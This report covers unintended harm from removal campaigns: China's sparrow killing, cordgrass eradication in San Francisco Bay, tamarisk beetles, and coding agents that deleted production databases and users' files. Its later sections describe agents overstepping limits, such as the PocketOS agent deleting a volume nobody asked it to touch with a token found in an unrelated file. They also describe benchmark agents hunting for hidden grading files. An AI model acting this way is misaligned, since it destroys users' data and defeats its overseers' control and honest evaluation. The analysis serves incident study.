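The estimated losses remained statistically significant after accounting for crop suitability, and the sparrow score was only weakly correlated with suitability for rice or wheat. Both results make it less likely that the losses arose because the Great Leap Forward hit grain-growing areas hardest and those areas also suited sparrows.

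The officials most eager to kill sparrows may also have been the most eager to enforce other harmful policies, so the researchers used habitat scores instead of reported kills. They also added provincial data on communal dining, political purges, cattle slaughter and steel production, and the estimated crop losses largely persisted. However, those data could not show differences between counties in the same province.

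Sweet potatoes provide a further check on the insect explanation, because they grow underground and are less exposed to insects such as locusts. In counties that suited sparrows, sweet potato output rose while rice and wheat output fell, as expected if insects were the cause. But after 1960, the government let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves and did not requisition them, so people in the hungriest counties had good reason to plant them whatever had caused the hunger.

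The largest gap in the evidence is data on insects. The gazetteers did not systematically record pest outbreaks, so the study measures the start and end of the cascade and infers the insects' role. The species of sparrow is also in some doubt. Frank and colleagues call the house sparrow the dominant species, whereas Salvador names the tree sparrow as the one driven almost to extinction. If the scores describe house sparrow habitat, they are a less reliable guide to where the campaign removed the most birds.

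### The other causes of the famine

Even if the headline estimates are right, other causes account for about four-fifths of the lost harvest and the great majority of the deaths. The Great Leap Forward moved many farm workers into industry. Collective farming weakened the incentive to work, and some peasants slaughtered their draft animals for meat before the collectives could take them. *Aftershock*, a study of company executives who lived through the famine, reports that farmers had to meet the state's grain quota before keeping any food or seed for themselves. Officials falsely reported high yields, which pushed the quotas up. *Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment* (2026) also lists rising grain exports and bad weather as causes, although Frank and colleagues cite research that found no sudden or abnormal change in basic weather conditions.

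Grain quotas also made the loss of the sparrows deadlier. During the campaign, the state demanded more grain from counties that suited sparrows, even as their harvests fell. Frank and colleagues think planners expected these counties to gain most from the killing. Alternatively, officials there may have exaggerated their harvests more, which would have raised both quotas and deaths even without more insect damage. That would not by itself explain the smaller harvests recorded in the gazetteers.

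The researchers doubt that killing sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the quotas. If they are right, many of the two million people died because of both the killing and the quotas, and a study of the quotas could count the same deaths again. The 6.5% of deaths attributed to killing sparrows therefore can't simply be added to the shares attributed to other causes.

### A campaign with no comparison area

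The research Zhu Xi wanted could have included leaving sparrows alone in some counties and comparing harvests over several years. Mao's original seven-year deadline allowed time for that. Instead, people killed sparrows everywhere at once and nearly finished within two years. An official who saw a poor harvest in 1959 could blame the loss of the sparrows, the shortage of farm workers or the weather, and had no untouched county for comparison. Decades later, the researchers had to use habitat scores instead.

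A trial would have needed to run for more than a year and use honest harvest figures. The estimated effect on wheat was close to zero in 1958, so a one-year trial might have found no harm and encouraged the government to go ahead. A longer trial could have revealed the losses while they were confined to a few counties, which sparrows from neighbouring counties could have recolonised.

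## San Francisco Bay: slowing cordgrass removal to protect an endangered bird

In 2005, government agencies began a campaign to eradicate an invasive cordgrass from San Francisco Bay's salt marshes. By 2011 they had removed 92% of it. Over the same period, the population of the California clapper rail, an endangered bird that nested and hid in the grass, fell by nearly half. Federal regulators then halted treatment in parts of the bay, and the agencies have since been looking for a way to remove the rest of the grass without losing the bird.

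### How the cordgrass spread

Cordgrasses grow on shores that the tide floods, and San Francisco Bay has a native species, Pacific cordgrass (*Spartina foliosa*). In the 1970s, the US Army Corps of Engineers introduced smooth cordgrass (*Spartina alterniflora*) from the Atlantic coast to reclaim marshland, according to UC Davis' *When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery*. The two species interbred. Their offspring then bred with both parent species, producing vigorous and highly fertile hybrids, according to Rohmer and Kerr's *2023-2024 Monitoring and Treatment Report* (2025). These hybrids make more seed than the native plant and can grow lower on the shore, so they spread over open mud. Their pollen also fertilises native cordgrass, which then produces hybrid seed.

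The agencies expected the hybrids to cover the mudflats where shorebirds feed, clog flood channels, trap pools of water where mosquitoes breed, and perhaps drive the native cordgrass to extinction. In 2000, California's State Coastal Conservancy and the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which also regulates harm to endangered species, set up the Invasive Spartina Project to eradicate the hybrids. Crews kill the plants mainly with herbicide. The infestation peaked in 2005 at 805 acres (326 hectares), not counting the gaps between stems. Crews usually have to treat an area five to ten times larger.

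### How the rail came to depend on it

Ornithologists now call the bird the California Ridgway's rail. It lives only in the bay's tidal marshes and had become rare because people had built on so much of its habitat. Rails need tall plants for nesting and for hiding when high tides cover the rest of the marsh. The hybrid cordgrass provided more of this cover than the native plants. *Endangered species management and ecosystem restoration* found more rails per acre in invasive cordgrass than in native, and concluded that removing it had caused the rail population to decline substantially.

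Biologists tracked 108 rails with radio transmitters between 2007 and 2010, during the eradication. In marshes full of hybrid cordgrass, they estimated that annual survival was 47% before treatment and 28% afterwards. In a marsh of native plants, it was 27%. This fits the idea that the hybrids had been protecting rails from predators, although statistical models that left out the treatment fitted the data about as well.

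When that study began, biologists knew that rails used the hybrids but not how much the hybrids helped them survive. On Macquarie Island and in China, too, experts knew about the dependency before anyone had measured it. In the bay, however, regulators responded to the falling rail numbers while some large stands of the plant remained. In 2011 and 2012, the Fish and Wildlife Service restricted treatment in what became 11 areas, mostly on the bay's eastern side.

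### A model of removal and replacement

In 2014, Adam Lampert of UC Davis and four colleagues published a model of the conflict in *Science*. It tracks the area of hybrid cordgrass and the area of native cordgrass over time. Managers choose how much hybrid to kill and how much native to restore. Both cost money, and the total has to fit a budget. As the University of Delaware's *Conflicting conservation goals* (2014) describes it, a plan must also leave enough cordgrass of either kind for the rails:

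hybrid area + native area ≥ minimum habitat for rails

In *Social-ecological challenges for cost-effective restoration of degraded ecosystems*, Lampert, Hastings and colleagues (2015) used data from the bay and optimal control, a mathematical method for finding the best whole sequence of actions. They found that if eradication were the only goal, the best plan would be to work as fast as possible, because any hybrid cordgrass left standing keeps spreading. With the habitat requirement included, the best plan is less intensive treatment over a longer period.

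A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose rails need 100 hectares of cordgrass, and the marsh has 130 hectares of hybrid and 10 of native. Planting adds 15 hectares of mature native cordgrass a year. Managers can safely kill 40 hectares of hybrid right away, but after that they can kill only 15 hectares a year, as native cordgrass replaces it.

| Years since start | Native | Hybrid, gradual removal | Total, gradual removal | Total, immediate eradication |
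|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Both plans produce the same marsh in the same year. Under immediate eradication, though, the rails have too little habitat until then and may not survive. Spending more on herbicide would not shorten the wait, which depends on how fast the native plants grow.

If managers did nothing, the rails would have plenty of cover at first, but the hybrid cordgrass would keep spreading over the mudflats and crossing with the native species. Anyone who tried to restore the marsh later would have less native grass to work with and more hybrid to kill. The model's plan avoids this by starting removal and planting together. High Country News' *The cordgrass and the clapper rail* explains that managers would remove the last of the hybrid only once native meadows were well established.

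However, the habitat rule may allow too much removal. It adds the areas of hybrid and native cordgrass together, but rails live more densely in the hybrid, so replacing each hectare of hybrid with a hectare of native could still leave fewer birds. My example also leaves out the hybrid's growth and its effect on native seed, both of which increase the drawbacks of waiting.

Hastings, one of the model's authors, concluded that managers need more freedom over when they spend money, because under a slow plan they may have to pay for planting now and for the last of the removal years later. For example, the San Francisco Bay Restoration Authority's *Restoration Authority Awards $4 Million for Invasive Spartina Removal* announced a project grant that ends on 30 June 2027. Crews generally can't begin treating marshes where rails breed until after 12 August, so work planned for that summer will need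 other money.

### What happened in the untreated marshes

The halt kept cover for the rails, but the hybrids continued to grow. At Fan Marsh and Citation Marsh, they eventually covered more ground than they had in 2005. By 2022, the restricted areas still awaiting full treatment held 87% of the bay's remaining 20.7 acres of invasive cordgrass. Seed from these areas also spread to places that crews had already cleared. In 2022, a park agency created a one-acre marsh beside one of the restricted areas, and hybrids had colonised it by the following year.

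As a compromise, managers sprayed part of Cogswell Marsh from the air with a herbicide dose that suppressed seed production without killing the plants. The hybrids there still provided cover, but they did not take over all the available habitat as they did at Fan Marsh.

The Fish and Wildlife Service allowed full treatment to resume in stages. After subdividing the original 11 areas into 15, it approved treatment in nine in 2018 and the other six in 2023, with starting dates spread over several years. Removal was slow across the bay but fast within each marsh. At three marshes where full treatment began in 2023, the area of hybrid cordgrass fell by 85% to 94% in a year. The model's plan could also be carried out marsh by marsh, but only if the rails could use other marshes in the meantime.

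At Fan Marsh's main section, surveyors found 17 rails in 2023 and nine in 2025. Across the areas approved for treatment in 2018, rail counts fell by about 10% a year from 2020 to 2025, or roughly 40% in total, according to the Invasive Spartina Project's *2025 California Ridgway's Rail Surveys* (2026). Counts rose by 31% in the last year of that period, so the decline may have ended. In areas treated continuously since 2012, counts rose by about 2% a year. This pattern is consistent with rail numbers falling after treatment and then slowly recovering, although the two groups of marshes may also differ in other ways.

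### Building the replacement

The project has planted native cordgrass, which gives rails cover while they feed along channels, and marsh gumplant, a shrubby plant that shelters them at high tide. It has also built small islands where they can escape the water. At North Creek Marsh, the planted cordgrass spread into large meadows, and the number of rails tripled in five years, to 27 in 2025. Two marshes had little native vegetation left after treatment, and surveyors have found no rails at one since 2021 or at the other since 2019. These are too few marshes to determine how much planting helps, especially since the last two were small and surrounded by city, but the results are consistent with the model.

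Rails have also moved into former salt ponds that other projects reopened to the tide. At one, Knapp Tract, the count rose from eight in 2025 to 16 in 2026. These new marshes provide replacement habitat without the need to clear an occupied marsh first. But hybrid cordgrass can easily invade them, so the rails' new habitat depends partly on continuing to remove the plant that used to shelter them.

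The latest results are encouraging for both goals. Rohmer and Kerr report 19.0 acres of invasive cordgrass in 2024, down from 22.9 in 2023. The Invasive Spartina Project's *Fall 2025 Update* (2025) reports that by the end of September 2025, crews had treated North Marsh, the largest remaining infestation, for the first time since 2010. The project's *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) puts the total reduction at nearly 98%.

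Surveyors play recorded rail calls at fixed points and count the birds they detect. They detected 692 rails in 2020, 543 in 2024 and 630 in 2025 in the same set of areas. In a slightly different set, they detected 633 in 2025 and 715 in 2026. These counts are not estimates of the whole population, which a separate analysis put at about 1,426 birds in 2019–2021.

The hardest decision still ahead is whether to treat two marshes in San Leandro Bay, Arrowhead Marsh East and MLK New Marsh. Neither has had full treatment since the restrictions began. In 2025, surveyors detected 630 rails, 77 of them in these two marshes. Treatment there can begin in 2027 at the earliest and depends on each year's rail counts.

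Establishing replacement cover before removing the hybrid cordgrass will also be difficult in these marshes. Much of the ground is too low for gumplant, and the project does not expect to plant native cordgrass in San Leandro Bay until hybrids are scarce, because the two would interbreed. The model's plan depends on managers being able to establish the native plant while the invader is still there. Where they can't, they have to provide replacement cover elsewhere, or the rails will have less cover for a time.

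China is also removing smooth cordgrass from its coast, to restore mudflats for fisheries and wading birds. *The First Record of the Slaty‐Breasted Rail Lewinia striata* reports another species of rail living in the grass at Dafeng, in eastern China, and notes that the removal does not include planting native vegetation. Wading birds have increased in cleared areas, but researchers have not yet assessed the effects on native birds that have come to depend on the cordgrass.

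### Tamarisk and the beetles nobody could recall

A similar conflict arose in the American Southwest, where tamarisk, a shrub or small tree from Eurasia, has taken over many riverbanks. The endangered southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird that used to nest in native trees, now often nests in tamarisk. Starting in 2001, the US Department of Agriculture released leaf beetles that strip the leaves from tamarisk. Repeated attacks weaken the plants and can kill them. A nest in a leafless tree has little protection from heat or predators.

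Officials kept the release sites well away from the flycatcher's nesting areas. They also expected the first beetles to do badly in the south, where shorter summer days made them go dormant too early. But people moved some beetles, others spread on their own, and southern populations evolved to stay active later in the season. Beetles reached flycatcher nesting areas in southern Utah within the decade.

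The department ended its release programme in 2010, but nobody could stop the beetles already in the wild, which kept breeding and spreading. UC Davis says the tamarisk programme was cancelled where the flycatcher nests, but this is true only of the releases.

Herbicide kills only the plants that a crew sprays, so the restrictions in San Francisco Bay took effect as soon as the crews stayed away. People can pause a removal programme only if they can stop whatever is doing the removing. In software, ending an AI agent's session stops the deletions it is making one at a time, but not a separate job it has set up to delete old files every night. An administrator who knows about that job can still switch it off.

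Land managers can still plant willows for the flycatcher, but the trees need years to grow, and managers cannot pause the beetles in the meantime as they can cordgrass removal.

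## Infrastructure deleted by coding agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

In February and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of two small organisations. DataTalks.Club teaches data engineering online, and PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Both also lost their automatic backups. They got their data back only because their hosting companies had copies that customers couldn't see.

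### DataTalks.Club: a cleanup with the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described the deletion of his course platform's database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The platform ran on infrastructure rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

On 26 February, Grigorev was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He combined the two anyway, which he thought would save about $5–10 a month.

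He managed this infrastructure with Terraform, a program he knew well enough to teach. A Terraform user writes a description of the servers, databases and networks they want. Terraform creates them and records each one in a *state file*, which links the description to the real objects at AWS. "terraform plan" compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, "terraform apply" makes those changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes every object recorded in the state file. The same command can therefore have very different effects depending on which state file is in the folder.

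| State file in the folder | Effect of "apply" | Effect of "destroy" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Creates everything in the description again | Removes nothing |
| File listing only the new duplicates | Creates whatever is still missing | Removes the duplicates |
| Production file | Adds only the new website's parts | Removes the course platform |

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the production state file, which he had assumed was in online storage, was still on the old one. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that without the file, Terraform planned to create about a hundred items when he expected five or six. He was running Claude in a mode that skips permission requests, so Claude started creating them before he noticed the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

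He then asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those. He says he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Claude started deleting duplicates through AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched a compressed archive containing the production state file from his old computer and pointed Claude to it so it could compare the new items with the old ones. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the state file there with the production one without Grigorev noticing.

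When some duplicates proved hard to delete, Claude proposed running "terraform destroy", reasoning that if Terraform had created them, removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. That reasoning had been sound until the state file changed. Grigorev saw the command, thought it made sense and let it run. The command deleted the course platform's database, private network, servers and load balancers.

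The missing state file explains only the duplicates. The course platform was not in danger until the file was restored, although Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

Grigorev at first expected a short interruption, because AWS backed up the database at 2 a.m. every night. AWS's event log showed that night's backup, but he couldn't open it. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. While he waited, he planned how to recover the course then in progress, but he expected to lose older courses permanently. AWS staff found a copy that was invisible from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

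Claude could have caught the mistake before running the command. Terraform can list what a destroy would remove, and that list would have included the production database. AWS also records each database's creation date, which would have distinguished the years-old production database from the items made that evening. Grigorev had asked to see a list before any deletion, so producing one was already part of the task.

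Claude could not have learned from any file that Grigorev was unaware of the swap, but it could have found out by asking him. It had no way to check whether AWS still had a copy, which AWS did. As far as Claude or Grigorev could tell, the deletion was irreversible.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody asked for

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the second deletion on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data on a *volume*, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

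The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that a program uses like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID number. Without asking for confirmation, Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

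Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. However, the explanation fits Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment.

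Published accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", so on Friday 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday and appears to confuse it with Crane's post.

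The accounts also disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. By the time Crane wrote his post, he had restored a three-month-old backup. Everything newer was missing, including the bookings of people arriving that morning to collect cars. He spent the day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage, which resembles this early stage. In Crane's post, 30 hours was the time since the deletion, and his customers were already working again, with gaps in their records.

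Railway then recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive both said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, stated that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. The best-supported account is that the agent deleted the data on 24 April and Railway restored all of it about two days later, after the loss had already disrupted the rental counters on Saturday.

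Before deleting the volume, the agent could have taken several steps:

- It could have looked up which environments used the volume, through the same Railway interface that it used for the deletion.
- It could have read Railway's *Backups*, which warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."
- It could have read Railway's instructions for the deletion command, which describe the result as permanent.
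- It could have asked Crane how to resolve the credential mismatch.

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and an earlier post by Abdelwahab described delayed deletion as the default. The agent's request used an older route that had no delay. An agent that had read only about the delay could reasonably have thought it had two days to cancel the deletion.

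The agent could not have checked whether Railway could recover the data. Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, the company still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible.

### Backups that depend on the original

In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents often destroyed a backup while leaving the original intact. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, deleting the original also deleted the backups, because they depended on it.

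Railway's backups are *copy-on-write*. A new backup shares its stored data with the live volume, and the system keeps a separate old version only of the parts that later change. This takes less space than copying the whole volume, and it lets customers undo a bad edit. But deleting the volume also deletes its backups.

AWS similarly tied its automatic backups to the database, which Grigorev hadn't known. AWS support told him that the deletion request had explicitly covered both.

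Both customers could see a list of recent backups and reasonably feel safe, but they also needed to know whether deleting the original would delete its backups. Restoring a backup while the original still existed would have shown that the backup contained usable data, but not whether it would survive the deletion.

Grigorev now keeps additional backups in separate storage that Terraform does not manage. He also tests the automatic backups every night. At about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table to check that the data is readable. It deletes the previous night's test copy only after this check. Railway now also delays deleting backups.

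Neither agent could have undone its deletion by Waghmare and Sufi's standard for exact restoration, because only the hosting company's staff could restore the data. Grigorev had to buy a better support contract to get their help quickly. Crane's post had a large audience, and it isn't clear how fast a customer with less publicity would have reached Railway's chief executive.

### Would one change have prevented the loss?

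People have blamed the agents' judgement, the users' supervision and the hosting companies' design. The sequence of steps in each deletion is known, so working out what would have happened if one thing had been different is easier than it is for Macquarie Island.

| Single change | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks what it will delete, and stops if it finds production | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
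| The user must approve each command | Probably makes no difference | Might prevent the deletion |
| The user keeps production out of the agent's reach | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| The host delays permanent deletion of data and backups | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage and avoids the missing bookings |

Grigorev says he does not blame Claude. But he also says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the destroy command, because he knows what that command does. This suggests that ordinary care by whoever ran the commands would have prevented the deletion. The case against the PocketOS agent's judgement is stronger, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it used a token meant for something else.

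Better judgement by the agents would have prevented both losses, but neither user had a dependable way to ensure it. Grigorev had explicitly told Claude to leave production alone. Crane was using what he called Anthropic's flagship model, with safety rules in the project's settings. The rules the agent quoted afterwards included one against guessing and one against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. These were instructions to the model, and nothing in Railway's system enforced them. Crane also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a serious bug in the product's "plan mode", which is supposed to stop an agent from making changes until the user approves.

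An approval prompt would have helped Grigorev only if it had shown him something new. He had already seen and agreed to "terraform destroy" because he believed the state file listed only duplicates. A prompt naming the production database would have given him a reason to refuse. A prompt might have led Crane to stop a deletion in the middle of a credentials task, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers.

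Limiting access would have been more effective than watching the agents. If Grigorev had followed Claude's advice and set up a separate Terraform project, the cleanup would not have involved the production state file. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, criticised Crane for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it, keeping no recent backup outside Railway, and apparently sharing a volume between staging and production. Without the token, the agent could not have made the deletion request. With separate volumes, it would probably have deleted only staging data. After the deletion, PocketOS could have used an outside backup to restore recent bookings the same day.

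In his post, Crane responds to the first criticism by saying that Railway's page for creating tokens had no warning about how much this one could do, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab disputes that tokens couldn't be limited, listing ones that cover a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that the page didn't make the right choice obvious.

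But those narrower tokens only limit where the holder can act. If the web addresses belonged to the production service, a token restricted to production might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. Railway did offer permissions for particular kinds of action through a separate login system it had designed for outside applications.

Crane was in contact with Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to cancel the deletion. Railway has since added this delay to the route the agent used. Crane also wants a confirmation step, but several Hacker News commenters doubted that it would help, because an agent trying to finish its task would send the confirmation too. A confirmation that only a person can give, such as a code sent to a phone, would avoid that problem.

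Grigorev had not used AWS's *deletion protection*, a setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off. It would have saved his database, although the destroy command could still have removed other parts of the platform, which he rebuilt fairly quickly. An agent with enough access can turn the setting off, but Claude was not trying to delete production, and AWS's refusal would have given it a reason to stop.

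Several different changes would each have prevented or greatly reduced the loss, so each party can correctly say that another could have avoided it. This makes blame hard to settle, but the changes aren't equally useful. Judgement and approval only help if someone recognises the danger before the command runs. Delaying the deletion can work even if the agent and the user are both wrong when the command runs, as long as somebody notices before the delay ends.

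### Amazon's Kiro outage

In a dispute over its own coding agent, Kiro, Amazon has argued that inadequate user supervision was to blame. On 20 February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in December 2025. According to the report, which cited people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

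Amazon replied that the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the event affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon blamed a user's misconfigured access controls and said AI's involvement was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

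The newspaper's account of what Kiro did and Amazon's account of the permissions can both be true. The environment would not have been deleted if Kiro had had tighter permissions or had chosen to repair it in place. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. This shows that the access was too broad, but not that Kiro's choice was sensible. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access.

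The public evidence is much thinner than for the other two cases. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, and neither account gives the sequence of commands.

### InfraBench: deleting data to repair a system

Incidents that reach the news can't show how often agents make such choices. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under controlled conditions on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a failed database or removing a crashed machine from a group. It covered 18 combinations of agent product and model, with three attempts per task. The agents had full administrative access, and nobody intervened while they worked.

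Several tasks used Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of the same data, called *replicas*, on different machines. If one machine has a fault, an agent can wipe that machine's replica and let the machine fetch a new one from the others. This is quick and often works, but if the other replicas are out of date or damaged, the agent may have erased the only good one.

Gao and colleagues had logs of 515 attempts, containing 16,511 commands. They used a language model to search the logs for dangerous actions and kept 27 findings. Most involved agents looking for the test's hidden grading files. Three were destructive file operations, and the examples include deleting live Cassandra replica data and wiping a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. As at PocketOS, the agents chose deletion to complete a repair.

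Three commands in 16,511 is not a reliable estimate of the risk, because some combinations had very few logs and the group warns that an unflagged command was not necessarily safe. A rate per command is also a poor measure of harm, since the PocketOS agent did its damage with a single command. One of the three commands came from Grok 4.5 running in Cursor, the combination with the second-highest overall score, so a high score on these tasks did not rule out a destructive shortcut.

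Inspecting before acting was not always safe either. In one task, agents had to recover a damaged database whose most recent changes were in a separate log file. Opening the database in the usual way could cause the database program to clean up that log and discard information needed for the recovery, so agents needed to copy the files first. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

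The agents also often failed to remove things they should have removed. They passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked after the repair, but only 38.9% of checks on cleanup. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, mostly from one, so the figure may not apply widely. Still, it suggests that making agents more reluctant to delete things would have a drawback. On the task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents almost always left the open-incident marker in place, even when they had restored the service.

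## File cleanups that reached beyond their target

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, had deleted files they hadn't asked it to touch. In September, another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agents were clearing temporary or test material, but they deleted real work because a name or link on the computer pointed to an unexpected location.

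### GPT-5.6 and the HOME variable

On a Mac or Linux computer, each user has a *home directory*, a folder that holds their documents, settings and most other files. Programs find it by looking up HOME, an *environment variable*, which is a named value that the operating system passes to each program it starts. A command can use this value by writing $HOME, which for a user called Anna might stand for /Users/anna.

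Programmers sometimes point HOME at an empty temporary folder, such as /tmp/test, to test a program without disturbing Anna's settings. The program then keeps its settings in that folder, and the programmer deletes the folder afterwards.

GPT-5.6 tried to do something similar in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and sometimes deleted the real home directory. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave this explanation in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Sottiaux called it "an honest mistake" and did not list the commands. One sequence that would have this result is:

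1. The agent runs a command that sets HOME to /tmp/test and starts the program.
2. The command finishes. The new value of HOME disappears with the session that set it.
3. In a new session, the agent runs a command to delete $HOME, meaning to remove /tmp/test.
4. The computer replaces $HOME with /Users/anna and deletes Anna's files.

The command in step 3 would have been safe in the earlier session. Similarly, what "terraform destroy" deleted at DataTalks.Club depended on which state file was in the folder. In both cases, reading the command was not enough to know what it would delete.

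On 9 July, OpenAI published the system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests, for GPT-5.6's general release. By 12 July, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) had recorded complaints from multiple developers. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database.

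The HOME mistake fits Shumer's loss. It is a less obvious explanation for Lemos's, because companies usually keep production databases on other machines. Sottiaux's team had looked into only "a handful of reports", and he described the circumstances in which deletions "most commonly" occurred, so there may have been other causes. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes "most commonly" to the stronger "almost always".

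Sottiaux said the deletions mostly affected people who had switched on full access mode and were running Codex without either its *sandbox* or auto review. The sandbox limits the files that commands can reach, and auto review checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a default sandbox that allows edits only in the current project's folder. With that setting, the same mistake could still have damaged the project, but Anna's other files would have been safe.

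Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that such deletions happen "extremely rarely". OpenAI planned three changes:

- updating the developer message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request
- steering more users towards safer permission modes
- adding safeguards to the software that runs the model's commands

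Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported on 20 August that OpenAI had patched the fault. The first of the three measures in the patch is another instruction to the model, like the safety rules that failed at PocketOS, while the other two can work even when the model is wrong about what it is deleting.

Small mistakes in commands had caused similar losses before. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then "~/", shorthand for the home directory (Willison, 2025, quoting Claude's diagnosis from the log). Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) relays a Reddit user's account of asking Codex, running GPT-5.3, for a script to remove Python's cache folders. The script wiped a whole drive, apparently because it marked quotation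 marks in a way that one Windows command program accepts and another misreads.

### A test copy linked to the live project

The September deletion involved a *junction*, a Windows file-system entry that looks like a folder but points to another folder. Suppose a developer has a live project in a folder called "live" and a test copy in one called "test". The project's data is large, so instead of copying it, the developer creates a junction in "test" that points to the data in "live". Anyone who opens the test copy sees all the data, but the computer stores it only once.

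To delete a folder, a program usually has to empty it first, including any folders inside it. If it finds a junction, which is a link to another folder, it should remove the link and leave the destination alone. If it treats the junction as an ordinary folder, it follows the link and deletes the live data at the destination.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a developer who had asked an agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but while rebuilding a test environment, the agent followed junctions into the live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and notes that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post describing the loss. The public evidence is therefore one person's account, although the mechanism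 is plausible.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history. Git normally keeps that history in a folder inside the project, so, as at PocketOS, the same mistake could delete both the data and the means of recovering it. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no copy on another machine.

The test copy depended on the live project, not the other way around, so looking for things that relied on the test copy would not have prevented this. The agent needed to check whether everything that appeared to be inside the test copy was really stored there.

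The two deletions therefore called for different checks. Printing $HOME just before the deletion would have shown Anna's real home directory. Printing the test folder's path would not have revealed the other problem, because the path was correct. The agent needed to list the folder's junctions, which Windows marks as such, and remove them before deleting the folder. Confining the agent to the project would probably not have helped either, because the developer had asked it to repair that project.

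Redirected folders may have contributed to another loss. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing about 240 gigabytes from drive D after asking Codex, running GPT-5.4, to move some downloaded source code there. The user had previously redirected standard Windows folders such as Downloads and Documents from drive C to drive D. This resembles the junction case, but the post doesn't establish that the redirection caused the deletion. Another user in the thread reported losing 700 gigabytes from drive C after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project.

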